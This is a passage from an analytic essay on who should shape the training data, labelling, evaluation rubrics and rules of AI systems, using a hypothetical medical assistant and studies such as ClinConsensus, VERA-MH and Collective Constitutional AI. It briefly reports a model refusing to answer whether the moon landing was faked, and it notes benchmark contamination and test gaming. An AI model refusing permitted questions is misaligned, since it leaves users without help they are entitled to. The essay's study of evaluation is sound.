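A company that discovers a serious fault late therefore has a strong reason to reject the proposal to fix it. More pilot rounds would help, since changes cost least during a pilot. The rule could also let the company postpone minor changes until the next version of the dataset, as long as it records them.

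A more serious objection is that changing the categories could make the labels inconsistent. If the company changes a category halfway through and keeps the old labels, the assistant will learn from two conflicting rules. The company should therefore number each version of the categories and re-label the old data before combining it with the new. Röttger and colleagues note that prescriptive annotation may need several rounds of revision anyway. Letting annotators propose categories fits that process well, but if they used their own categories before the company approved them, they would no longer all be applying the same rules.

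The case for a single rule is strongest in safety work. Whether the assistant tells someone how much paracetamol would be fatal must not depend on which annotators happened to read similar requests. Keeping the groups' answers separate, as in the last row of the table, would not settle how the assistant should respond. For such requests the company needs prescriptive annotation and someone with the authority to decide the rule.

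This rules out giving each group its own label, but the groups could still have a formal role in writing the rule. A single rule arguably makes review more important, because every annotator will repeat its mistakes. The company also needs a default for cases still in the log. It could tell annotators to use the stricter label until it decides, but that is also risky in medicine, because hiding an accurate post about the maximum dose could lead a reader to take too much.

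### When a language model does the labelling

The company may use a language model instead of hiring annotators and give it the prompt "Mark this post as harmful if it could lead a patient to hurt themselves or others." This prompt now sets the task, the categories and the instructions. Whoever writes it also makes many of the small decisions that annotators and their managers used to make, and may not notice doing so.

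When a model labels every post as asked, no questions are added to the log, so it stays empty, as it would have in Sofia. Munir and colleagues describe a shift from people producing labels to people checking labels that models have produced. Checkers tend to accept a plausible label instead of doing the work needed to disagree with it. With millions of items, they can check only a small share anyway. The review recommends giving experts from the affected community a final veto over automated labels, but doesn't test this proposal.

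The pharmacist and some of the forum's users could hold rights over the prompt, including a right to propose changes and get an answer. This would be more useful than a veto over 20,000 separate labels, which would be hard to use. They could also label 300 posts themselves before seeing the model's labels, so that the model doesn't influence them. The prompt should include a "none of these" option, and the company should send posts with that label to people.

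Comparing prompts is another way to find the difficult cases. According to research that Munir and colleagues cite, the results of automated moderation can depend heavily on the prompt's format. Suppose the company tries two wordings that both seem reasonable, and the model gives different labels to 800 of the 20,000 posts. The pharmacist could read 100 of those 800 in less than two hours, at a minute each, and would probably learn more from them than from 100 random posts.

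Re-labelling is the most expensive part of the role when people do the work, but it becomes cheap with a model, because the company can run a new prompt on every post. But an engineer can then also change the meaning of "harmful" in an afternoon without anyone else knowing. The log therefore has to include every version of the prompt and the model that used it, and reviewers need to see any change before the company trains on the new labels.

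## Designing evaluations: what is measured, how it is scored and what counts as passing

Once the company has trained its assistant on the text and labels it chose, it has to find out whether the advice is any good. Whoever designs the test makes five choices:

- the quality: what the test should measure, such as safe medical advice
- the definition: what an answer must do to show that quality
- the items: which questions the model has to answer
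- the scoring: who or what judges the answers, by which criteria and with what weights
- the pass mark: which score is good enough

Early choices limit later ones. If the definition of what is measured leaves out emergencies, nobody will write test items about them, and an assistant that mishandles them can still pass, even with a pass mark of 99 per cent.

### Does the test measure safe advice?

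Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. Nobody can measure safety directly, so a test designer has to pick something observable to stand in for it. Suppose the company uses 1,000 multiple-choice questions from pharmacy exams, and the assistant gets 90 per cent right. The questions state each patient's age, kidney function and other medicines. The man with the sore back mentions only one medicine and says nothing about his kidneys. A safe assistant would have to ask him for the missing details, and the exam can't show whether this one does.

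*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) sorts the evidence for construct validity into three kinds. Content validity is whether a test covers the whole quality or only the part that is easy to score. The pharmacy exam covers facts about drugs but leaves out asking questions and recognising emergencies. Criterion validity is whether scores match something outside the test. The company could ask pharmacists to read 200 real conversations with each of several versions of the assistant, then check whether the versions with higher exam scores gave fewer dangerous answers. The third kind of evidence comes from comparing measures with one another. Exam scores should rise and fall with scores on other safety tests, but not with something irrelevant such as answer length.

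Tests that score only a medical model's diagnosis can lack content validity. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Consilium* that a model can name the right disease and still give a poor second opinion, because a second opinion may also change the treatment, find missing information or point out a neglected risk. They tested eight models on published hospital cases, using a rubric developed by physicians with separate criteria for, among other things, factual grounding, patient management and safety. Asking for a structured report improved the overall scores of seven models, most clearly on management, which a test of diagnosis alone would not have measured.

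A definition of safe advice should therefore start from what people worry about. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe how to turn such worries into things an evaluator can observe. Their example is a rail operator that wants to screen job applicants with AI. A manager asks whether the tool saves staff time or creates more work, and the team defines this concern as productivity and specifies signs to look for. They want the process to include the people who decide whether to use the system, those who will use it or answer for it, and those the choice of criteria could help or harm. They also distinguish between what a team can learn from a model's outputs and what it can learn only by watching people use the system.

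For the health assistant, the pharmacist might propose that advice is safe if the assistant asks for missing facts that would change its answer, gives no false doses or interactions, and sends people with warning signs to emergency care. A doctor from an overcrowded emergency department might add that it should not send people who have no warning signs. A patients' group might want wording that a frightened person can follow. These requirements are all reasonable, but a single answer may not meet them all.

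### How weights decide which answer wins

Suppose a user writes that his lips have swollen since he started lisinopril. This rare reaction can block the airway. Answer A explains the cause accurately and in plain words but does not tell him to get help. Answer B is equally accurate and tells him to call an ambulance, but its language is technical. The table shows both answers' scores under two sets of weights.

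| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Advises emergency care | No | Yes | 2 | 5 |
| Plainly worded | Yes | No | 3 | 2 |
| **Score for A** | | | 8 of 10 | 7 of 12 |
| **Score for B** | | | 7 of 10 | 10 of 12 |

The weight for accuracy does not affect the ranking, because both answers earn it. B ranks higher whenever emergency advice has more weight than plain wording. The weights can also decide which answer passes. With a pass mark of 75 per cent, only A passes under the first weights (A scores 80 per cent and B 70), and only B passes under the second (A scores 58 per cent and B 83).

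A pharmacist would surely choose the second set for swollen lips. But lisinopril also commonly causes a dry cough, and telling everyone with a cough to call an ambulance would be bad advice. The right weights depend on the case, which is a good reason to write a separate rubric for each.

Subtracting points for harmful advice helps, but an answer can earn them back. A reply that loses 5 points for telling someone to double his dose still scores 7 if it earns 12 for other things. A developer that wants some errors to fail an answer outright has to write that into the scoring rule.

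Giving every criterion equal weight is still a choice about how much each one matters. In *ClinConsensus*, the Chinese medical test, each case has 30 yes-or-no criteria that count equally, so an answer loses no more points for omitting emergency advice than for omitting a minor detail. The researchers acknowledge that equal weights do not reflect how serious different errors are, and they leave weighting and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

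### What physicians bring to a test

For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging replies in 5,000 health conversations. According to a comparison in *ClinConsensus*, the median conversation has 11 criteria, each with positive or negative points, and GPT-4.1 checks which ones a reply meets. Models generated most of the conversations, so the physicians had more influence over what counts as a good reply than over what people ask.

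The *ClinConsensus* team gave physicians more of the work. Drawing on their own practice, 141 physicians wrote and checked 2,500 cases. Writing took about 8 hours for an easy case and 16 for a hard one, and nearly 30,000 hours in total. A physician other than the author reviewed every case.

The team also measured how far physicians agree when they apply the criteria. Two groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, judged the same 2,750 answers from 11 models, making 82,500 decisions each. The measure was Macro-F1. Suppose two physicians judge 100 criteria. They agree that an answer meets 40 and misses 40, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. The F1 score for "met" is

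2 × 40 / (2 × 40 + 20) = 0.80.

It is also 0.80 for "not met", and Macro-F1 is the average of the two.

Macro-F1 between the two groups ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model, with an average of 0.772. Macro-F1 does not correct for chance. Both groups accepted roughly half of the criteria, so they would have agreed on about half of them by chance, and 0.772 corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.54. Caban proposes minimum values for Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure: 0.67 for exploratory tests, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. These minimums are not settled standards, but the physicians' agreement would probably have fallen below all three.

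Much of the disagreement seems to come from differing medical views rather than careless marking. The groups agreed least on answers from Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Many of the disputed answers were broadly plausible but left emergency thresholds, limits on medicines or follow-up plans implicit. More careful marking would not settle how explicit safe advice has to be, which the definition needs to specify.

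### Where the pass mark comes from

*ClinConsensus* bases its threshold on how well physicians scored. Physicians from top-grade hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians scored the answers. These answers met an average of 10.19 of the 30 criteria, so *ClinConsensus* set the threshold at 10. But the median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have fallen short.

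All 11 models met a larger share of the criteria (40 to 52 per cent) than the physicians did (34 per cent), although GPT-5.1 rather than a physician scored the models. The higher scores don't necessarily mean that the models give safer advice, because answers earn credit for whatever they state explicitly and the physicians may have written shorter ones. The researchers also say that 10 is not a threshold for clinical safety.

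Their scoring rule gives no credit for meeting fewer than 10 criteria, and steadily more from there. For an answer that meets *s* criteria,

credit = max(0, *s* − 9) / 21.

Suppose model X meets 15 of 30 criteria for each of two patients, while model Y meets 27 for one and 3 for the other. Both meet half of the criteria on average. If the score is the share of answers that meet at least 10 criteria, X scores 100 per cent and Y scores 50. But under the *ClinConsensus* rule, X scores 29 per cent and Y scores 43, because Y's excellent answer raises its score by more than its useless one lowers it. A reviewer who cares most about the worst-served patient should object to this rule, even if she approves of all 30 criteria.

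To judge a pass mark, a reviewer also needs to know how many items the test contains. Suppose the company will release the assistant only if it gets at least 80 per cent of the emergency items right. A version that would handle 75 per cent of such emergencies correctly has a 26 per cent chance of passing a test with 50 items, and less than a 1 per cent chance with 500.

### Clinician-written and model-written rubrics

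Physicians' time is expensive, so developers would like models to write the rubrics too. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested this on software that listens to medical consultations and drafts updates to the patient's record. The study used 823 cases, 736 of them from real consultations, and 20 clinicians wrote two rubrics for each case.

For each case, a clinician compared three to five notes that the software had drafted, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric of weighted criteria. An LLM judge then scored those two notes three times each, and the team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Only 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics passed this check. Clinicians evidently find it hard to write down even a judgment they have just made in a form that a model can apply.

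OpenAI's o3 model also wrote one rubric per case, and these rubrics did not have to pass the check. Each cost about 2 cents, compared with $29.50 for one written by a clinician.

The researchers then had each rubric rank ten notes per case from each of seven versions of the software. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of notes:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

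For the first version, the median tau between two clinicians' rubrics was 0.55, which means that they put about 35 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten notes in the same order if there were no ties. The median between a clinician's rubric and the model's was 0.39, or about 31 pairs. For the last three versions, clinicians' rubrics agreed less with one another (0.38 to 0.43), and the model's agreed with them at least as well as they did with one another (0.42 to 0.46).

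One reason is that the notes had improved. The median score rose from about 84 to 95 per cent, so there were fewer real differences on which the rubrics could agree. Shah and colleagues also say the model-written rubrics got better at ranking notes as clinicians would. But the model wrote only one rubric per case, so its rubrics stayed the same as the notes changed between versions. The set-up may also partly explain the agreement, because the same LLM judge applied every rubric, and each rubric had to include one criterion for completeness and one for not repeating the record, typically out of about five.

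Similar rankings do not show similar clinical judgment in any case, as the researchers themselves point out. Suppose the pharmacist and a model each write a rubric for the ibuprofen question, and each rubric gives up to 10 points:

| Reply | Pharmacist's rubric | Model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, asks about kidneys | 9 | 9 |
| Short, asks about kidneys | 6 | 6 |
| "Yes, that's fine" | 1 | 2 |
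| Detailed, never mentions kidneys | 2 | 8 |

The two rubrics rank the first three replies identically, even though the pharmacist's gives points for the question about kidneys and the model's gives points mainly for detail. When the fourth reply is added, the rubrics still agree on five of the six pairs, and tau is 0.67, higher than any median in the study. But the model's rubric ranks a detailed answer that could harm someone above a short, safe one.

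Shah and colleagues recommend using both kinds of rubric, with the clinicians' as a check on the model's. This seems sensible, especially if clinicians write the rubrics for the most dangerous cases and read the replies whose scores differ most between the two kinds. However, the evidence comes from one product, whose maker, Canvas Medical, paid for the clinicians' work and employs several of the researchers.

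### Opening the design to other people

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of suicide. One language model plays the user, following one of 100 invented profiles that clinicians checked. A second model judges the conversation by answering up to 35 narrow questions, mostly yes or no. These cover whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, responds supportively and is clear about its limits as an AI system.

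After announcing the test, the team invited comments for 60 days from clinicians, AI developers, people with lived experience, advocacy groups and policymakers. It also made the criteria and profiles readable for people who don't program, and published the code so that anyone could keep suggesting changes. Belli and colleagues do not report which comments changed the design or whether commenters received replies, so it isn't evident that the right to comment included a right to a reply.

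The narrow questions seem to have helped, and the team says they made ratings more consistent. Clinicians who rated the same conversations reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77, above the 0.70 that Caban proposes for safety scores but below the 0.80 for deciding whether to deploy. However, the questions cover only the chatbot's text, so they leave out any system that passes the user to a human, which some commenters might well consider more important than the wording.

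Reviewers should also look at who plays the user. In early versions of VERA-MH, the simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team changed the instructions to make the users more realistic, but the profiles still mainly reflect people in the United States. In research Caban describes, the success rate of AI agents on a shopping test varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents also did worse with speakers of African American English than with speakers of Standard American English.

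Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, asked experts for help before generating the test items, whereas public comment usually starts once a draft exists. They worked with social workers in American schools who use chatbots to prepare questions for teachers. A form with eight fields covered who would use the chatbot, what a good response does and what every test item must contain. The researchers filled in a first version based on earlier workshops, and six social workers revised it with them until everyone agreed. A language model then wrote the items.

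Truong and colleagues check the resulting items for coverage (whether they include everything in the experts' definition) and diversity (whether they differ enough from one another). They also check content realism and stylistic realism by comparing the items' situations and writing with examples from real users. If the pharmacist names three kinds of user (patients, parents and carers) and four kinds of risk, there are 12 combinations. A set of 600 items with none about carers and overdoses, and none about parents and interactions, covers 10 of the 12, or 83 per cent, and the assistant's average score would not show that two are missing.

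The social workers consistently found these items more realistic than items a model had written from a two-sentence description and some examples. The study was small, with six people each reading five items of each kind. The experts had more say over the definition than many test users get, but the form did not include setting a pass mark.

### What reviews of existing tests have found

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 tests for language models. More than half of the tests used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none, and slightly under half offered no argument or evidence for their construct validity. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. He chose the papers to illustrate common failures, so this is not an estimate for the whole field.

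Other faults are in the tasks. Caban describes a study of ten tests for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven. In one of those tests, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks.

OpenAI found the opposite fault in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software and automatic checks score the result. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI released an audit in February 2026 of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole test) had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the test was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

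Experts also make mistakes when they write test problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, hired mathematicians to write the very hard problems in its FrontierMath test. It later found errors in 42 per cent of the problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

The faults reviewers find depend on how they choose which items to check. Looking at items that strong models fail is an efficient way to find wrong answer keys and unfair checks, but it will miss items that let bad answers through. The pharmacist should therefore also read some of the answers that passed. She could test the scoring by submitting a useless reply, such as "Please consult a professional", to every item and seeing how many points it earns.

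### Who owns a test and who may see it

OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI and Epoch AI did not disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised the model's results on the test. The two organisations had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Branford and Kraft argue that this arrangement undermined trust in the result, though they do not show that OpenAI trained on the problems. A model that has seen the problems in training may score highly only because it remembers them.

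Training on similar problems can also inflate a score, as can the way a developer runs the test. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different tests.

Developers also own some of the main medical tests. OpenAI made HealthBench, and researchers at Alibaba made *ClinConsensus*, which compares 11 models, including two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers discarded cases on which models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google had together scored above 50 per cent. This keeps the test difficult, but it might put later models from those three companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still came first, so there is no obvious sign that the selection favoured Qwen.

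Partial release can give experts uneven access to a test. Anyone can download the 900 easiest *ClinConsensus* cases with their criteria, but researchers must request the other 1,600 and agree not to use them commercially. Questions about how to take medicines are nearly twice as common among the hardest cases as in the whole set, so a pharmacist who looked only at the public cases would see relatively few of the questions she is best placed to judge.

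The company could give her full access to its private items while keeping them from the people who train the assistant. An outside evaluator working inside the company could hold the items instead. In either case, the rule should require the company to disclose who paid for the test, record who opens the items and state in writing any ban on training with them.

### Wider participation, comparability and secrecy

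Branford and Kraft see these problems as a matter of power as well as measurement. A successful test shapes the work of many people who had no part in designing it, because researchers need good scores to win attention and citations. If the best-known tests are in English, a team that improves a model's Yoruba gets little credit, and developers have less reason to pay for Yoruba text. Large companies can afford to compete for top scores and can use them to sell their products.

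Drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, they call this a structural injustice, which can arise even when most people involved mean well. They consider it avoidable because the most powerful companies could change it. They want more people to help decide what tests measure, and they want tests to suit particular places and uses.

Branford and Kraft also warn that asking the public for ratings is not enough. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, anyone can compare answers from two models and vote for one, but voters have no authority over the test itself. Branford and Kraft cite critics who say that companies use this free labour to improve their products, while the voters have no opportunity to deliberate or dissent.

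Their argument explains well why a flawed test can stay popular. It supports any particular remedy less well, because they do not show that tests with more participants predict real-world behaviour better. They also go too far in calling many tests "largely useless" because their developers published no evidence of validity. Such a test may still be valid, although users have no good reason to assume it is.

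Wide participation can also make scores hard to compare. If ten hospitals each write their own definition, items and weights, a score of 80 per cent at one means something different from 80 per cent at another. Branford and Kraft accept that science needs some shared standards. VERA-MH has a milder version of this problem. Its team reports 20 numbers for each chatbot instead of a single score, which preserves detail but, as Belli and colleagues admit, makes chatbots harder to compare.

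Openness can also make a test easier to cheat. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, so a chatbot can't memorise them. But the 100 profiles are public and fixed, and a developer could train a chatbot to do well on those profiles. Private items can leak, and each additional reader adds to the risk. If 40 reviewers each independently have a 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent.

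These drawbacks weigh against showing everyone the items, but much less against letting many people shape the rest of the test. Forty patients and clinicians could help decide the definition, the weights and the pass mark without seeing any hidden items. The pharmacist and two colleagues could then write the items. Hospitals could share a core set of questions to keep their results comparable, and add sections for local needs.

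The forty would still have to trust that the hidden items match the definition they agreed on. The company could let them check by retiring a fifth of the items after each release, publishing the retired items with the assistant's answers and scores, and adding new ones in their place.

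## Who should hold the role: experts, data workers, affected people or the public

The company could ask forty patients and clinicians to help design its test, or forty annotators, or forty adults chosen at random. There is a different reason to include each group. Clinicians have expertise, annotators know the data because they produce it, patients live with the consequences of bad advice, and members of the public can claim a democratic say in decisions that affect a whole society.

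### Four grounds for a say

The case for experts is the easiest to make. The pharmacist knows that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of someone who takes lisinopril, and a product manager probably doesn't. But she is trained to know what might happen to the man with the sore back, not to decide how much inconvenience he should accept to avoid a small risk. Experts also disagree, as the *ClinConsensus* physicians did about how explicit safe advice has to be. Experts are therefore suited to decisions that depend largely on facts, such as the reference set for a medical filter, the wording of rubric criteria and the trusted answers used to check annotators.

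Annotators gain knowledge that the pharmacist lacks. An annotator who has read 10,000 forum posts knows which ones fit no category, where two instructions conflict and how often the time limit forces her to guess. This knowledge is useful for decisions about categories, instructions, time limits and quality checks, and about the prompt if a model takes over the labelling. But she sees only the posts the company sends her and may never learn how her labels affect the model, so she is poorly placed to judge a data mixture or a pass mark.

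The argument from exposure is mainly about fairness. If the assistant gives bad advice, the patient suffers the kidney damage, so it seems wrong to impose that risk on him without giving him a say. But exposed people are numerous and disagree, and the company usually picks the few who speak for them. Exposure gives people the strongest claim over decisions about which harms matter most, such as the definition of safe advice, the weights in a rubric and the pass mark.

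People who never use an assistant should still have a democratic say in how it behaves, because the way a general-purpose model handles political arguments or sexual content can affect a whole society, and no expert can settle how it should handle them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles people widely consider fair instead of trying to find the true moral theory. On this view, people who dislike the result may still accept it if the procedure gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

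A company's public consultation lacks much of what gives a democratic decision its authority. Participants can't vote the managers out, and a sample from one country can't represent users in another. A majority may also outvote the few people most at risk. The democratic case for giving the public a role is much stronger for the broad value choices in a model specification than for a rubric on drug interactions.

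Experts' and annotators' knowledge justifies giving them a role because it improves decisions, so that reason weakens if the company can get the same knowledge elsewhere. If a model learns to write medication rubrics as well as the pharmacist does, the company has less reason to ask her. Patients would still have a claim to a role even if a model could predict their wishes correctly, because a prediction doesn't give them a say in the decision.

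### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried giving the public a say in 2023. They worked with a survey company to recruit 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not let them balance the sample by race. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably improved the answers, but it excluded people who have never followed AI and may still be affected by it.

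Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes a project that asked people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. To reduce duplicates and nonsense, the researchers made everyone vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers removed some, including a demand that the AI report illegal activity, because they did not think a set of principles could achieve them.

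A program then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The researchers ranked each statement by its group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the estimated share of each group that agrees:

GAC = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A contains 80 per cent of the participants. If 95 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B agree with a statement, 88 per cent of all participants support it. But the statement's GAC is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, below the project's cutoff of 0.723. The measure stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also removes contested questions. Suresh and colleagues note that the final list left out the question of whether the model should put individual or collective good first.

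Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 ideas, so the researchers took the highest-ranked public statements until they had 95 too. They wanted the two lists to be similar enough for the same training method to work on both. Three people merged overlapping statements, and the team reworded the results as instructions for choosing between two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

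The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half of their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent). When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model's answer gave reasons why it was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

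Paid raters found the two models about equally helpful. When they compared the models for harmlessness, the scores differed by 22 Elo points, which means the higher-scoring model would be expected to win about 53 per cent of comparisons. But Huang and colleagues call this score harmlessness in their text and harmfulness in their table, so it is unclear which model the raters considered safer.

The experiment is good evidence that public input can change a model, but weaker evidence that participants got the behaviour they wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution. Participants also saw no examples of a model applying their rules, did not discuss the statements with one another, and had no say over which principle should take priority when two conflicted.

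Anthropic later adopted one principle from the project for its commercial models. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) describes it as an instruction to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the other principles were ones the company had published in May 2023. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a longer constitution that explains the company's reasons. The announcement mentions feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no new round of public input.

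The participants' votes therefore decided much of what went into the experimental model, but Anthropic decided what to keep for the models it sold.

### OpenAI's public survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that asked people about answers instead of rules. The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably want different answers to them. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored ready-made rubric items and wrote their own.

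The company then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They agreed more often on honesty and fairness, and less often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure does not measure public approval of the specification, because participants did not review the document. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree on half of them. GPT-5 was also trained on human preference data, so it may have matched people's rankings partly for reasons unrelated to the specification. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced the result and that a different model might interpret the same text differently.

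OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes and tested which would bring the automated rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher realised that people would want the model to take account of indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed.

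Internal reviewers then decided what to adopt, weighing the proposals against OpenAI's safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks such as large-scale manipulation. It was reasonable to consider such risks, since someone ranking four answers to a single prompt has little reason to think about what would happen if millions of people received the same reply. OpenAI accepted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants, and it concedes that it may have misunderstood what they meant.

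In August 2025 OpenAI promised that the changes it had accepted would appear in the next release of the specification. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published the following March, attributes many changes to public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input, but does not separate the survey's contribution from the rest. It describes collective alignment as a continuing investment but gives no results from a second survey. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text, so on the scale of decision rights the public can comment but not decide.

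### Who counts as affected

Asking affected people is harder when a model has no fixed purpose. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) trace "stakeholder" to management theory, where its narrow meaning covers only people whose support an organisation needs to exist, and its wide meaning covers anyone who can affect the organisation's work or be affected by it. They ask whether the wide meaning includes everyone when an AI system is public-facing.

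Ajmani and colleagues are especially interested in people who influence AI systems without having any direct contract with them. For example, Reddit's moderators made more than 8,000 forums private in protest at the site's data deals with AI companies. The health assistant would involve many such people. A nurse's old forum posts may have helped to train it, and the man with the sore back may pass its advice on to his brother. Ajmani and colleagues argue that people need to be informed before they can consent, and need to consent before they can have real influence. The nurse can't object to the use of her posts if she doesn't know the company has them.

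Suresh and colleagues respond by dividing the work into three layers. The foundation is the general model, and the surface is a particular application, such as a hospital's chatbot. Between these two layers is a "subfloor" for a whole field such as clinical care, where people who know the field would develop shared data, audits and rules. Non-profits, unions, local governments or community groups would mostly own this layer, because a company that answers to shareholders has little incentive to share control.

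Their main example is an invented case about software that transcribes medical appointments. Patient organisations would pool recordings of dialects and accents that the software might handle badly. One organisation might ask Black midwives which errors to look for, while another might focus on mental health among Asian Americans. The organisations could use the recordings to improve a shared model and test it for the risks they had identified. Each clinic would then decide with its own patients and staff whether to use the software.

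This makes the questions much easier to answer. Suresh and colleagues contrast a teacher asked whether a model should value respect above clear intentions with one considering a tutoring tool for her own class. A shared layer also saves effort. If pharmacists and patients agreed on a medication rubric once, ten health apps could use it, and each would need to add only the questions specific to its own users.

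But the developer of the general model would still choose its pretraining data. If a quality filter had removed the dosing handbooks, a healthcare group could supply them to its own version but would have to persuade the developer to change the filter. Suresh and colleagues hope that organisations in the same field could put pressure on developers together. In their example from journalism, publishers jointly demand payment for articles used in training and the removal of those used without permission. Pharmacists may have less leverage than publishers because they usually don't own the text the developer wants.

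The proposal is a blueprint with hypothetical examples. Suresh and colleagues leave open who would be responsible if a fault in the general model harmed a patient through an app built on the shared layer. They also recognise that a very broad shared layer could centralise power again, and that participation takes time from people who may have little to spare.

### What data workers can afford to say

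Annotators are easier to identify than affected people, but they may have good reasons to keep quiet. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Google's parent company and its suppliers. Median pay was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. About two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available. At the median pay and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting a week reduce the effective rate to $13.59 an hour.

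The union has an interest in showing that conditions are bad, and people with grievances may be more likely to answer its survey, so the percentages may not represent data workers in general. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also argue that workers' lack of control makes AI systems riskier. The survey gives this some support, since 87 per cent of respondents said they regularly received tasks without adequate training, but it did not measure the safety of the systems they worked on.

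Bianet heard similar complaints from two better-qualified contractors who spoke anonymously. One had been billing 20 hours a week but got only three hours of work over her last two weeks. The other had worked with a team of 30 for two years when they all learned by email that the project was over. Two accounts can't show how common such treatment is, but they suggest that professional qualifications don't protect data workers from suddenly losing work.

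Annotators with insecure work risk losing income if they object candidly. Suppose an annotator on the median pay thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that complaining about an instruction will get her removed from the project, and that finding similar work would take ten weeks. Her expected loss is 0.05 × 10 weeks × $435 a week, or about $218, more than 14 hours' pay. If she is right about the instruction, the company gains but she gets nothing. On the first contractor's project, workers worried that one badly rated task could get them removed, and team leaders rarely answered their questions.

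Confidentiality clauses add to the problem. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say workers need to be able to organise without fear of breaking restrictive non-disclosure agreements. A clause that lets an annotator complain to her manager may still stop her from asking an outside pharmacist whether an instruction is dangerous.

A promise from the developer may not help much, because another company often controls the work. Anthropic writes in its account of Claude 3 that outside platforms engage and manage the data workers on its projects. The health company would therefore have to write protections into its contract with the platform. It could require the platform to pay annotators for time spent on questions and to keep the names of those who object from whoever assigns the tasks. The company could also let annotators talk to the pharmacist in confidence. Workers might trust these promises more if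 a union or works council could enforce them.

### When clinicians and patients disagree

Suppose the company asks 12 clinicians and 8 patients whether the ibuprofen rubric should include a new criterion that the assistant should ask about kidney disease and other medicines before giving any advice. Eleven clinicians support it, but only two patients do. The other six patients say somebody in pain on a Sunday night will give up on an assistant that only asks questions and will take the ibuprofen anyway.

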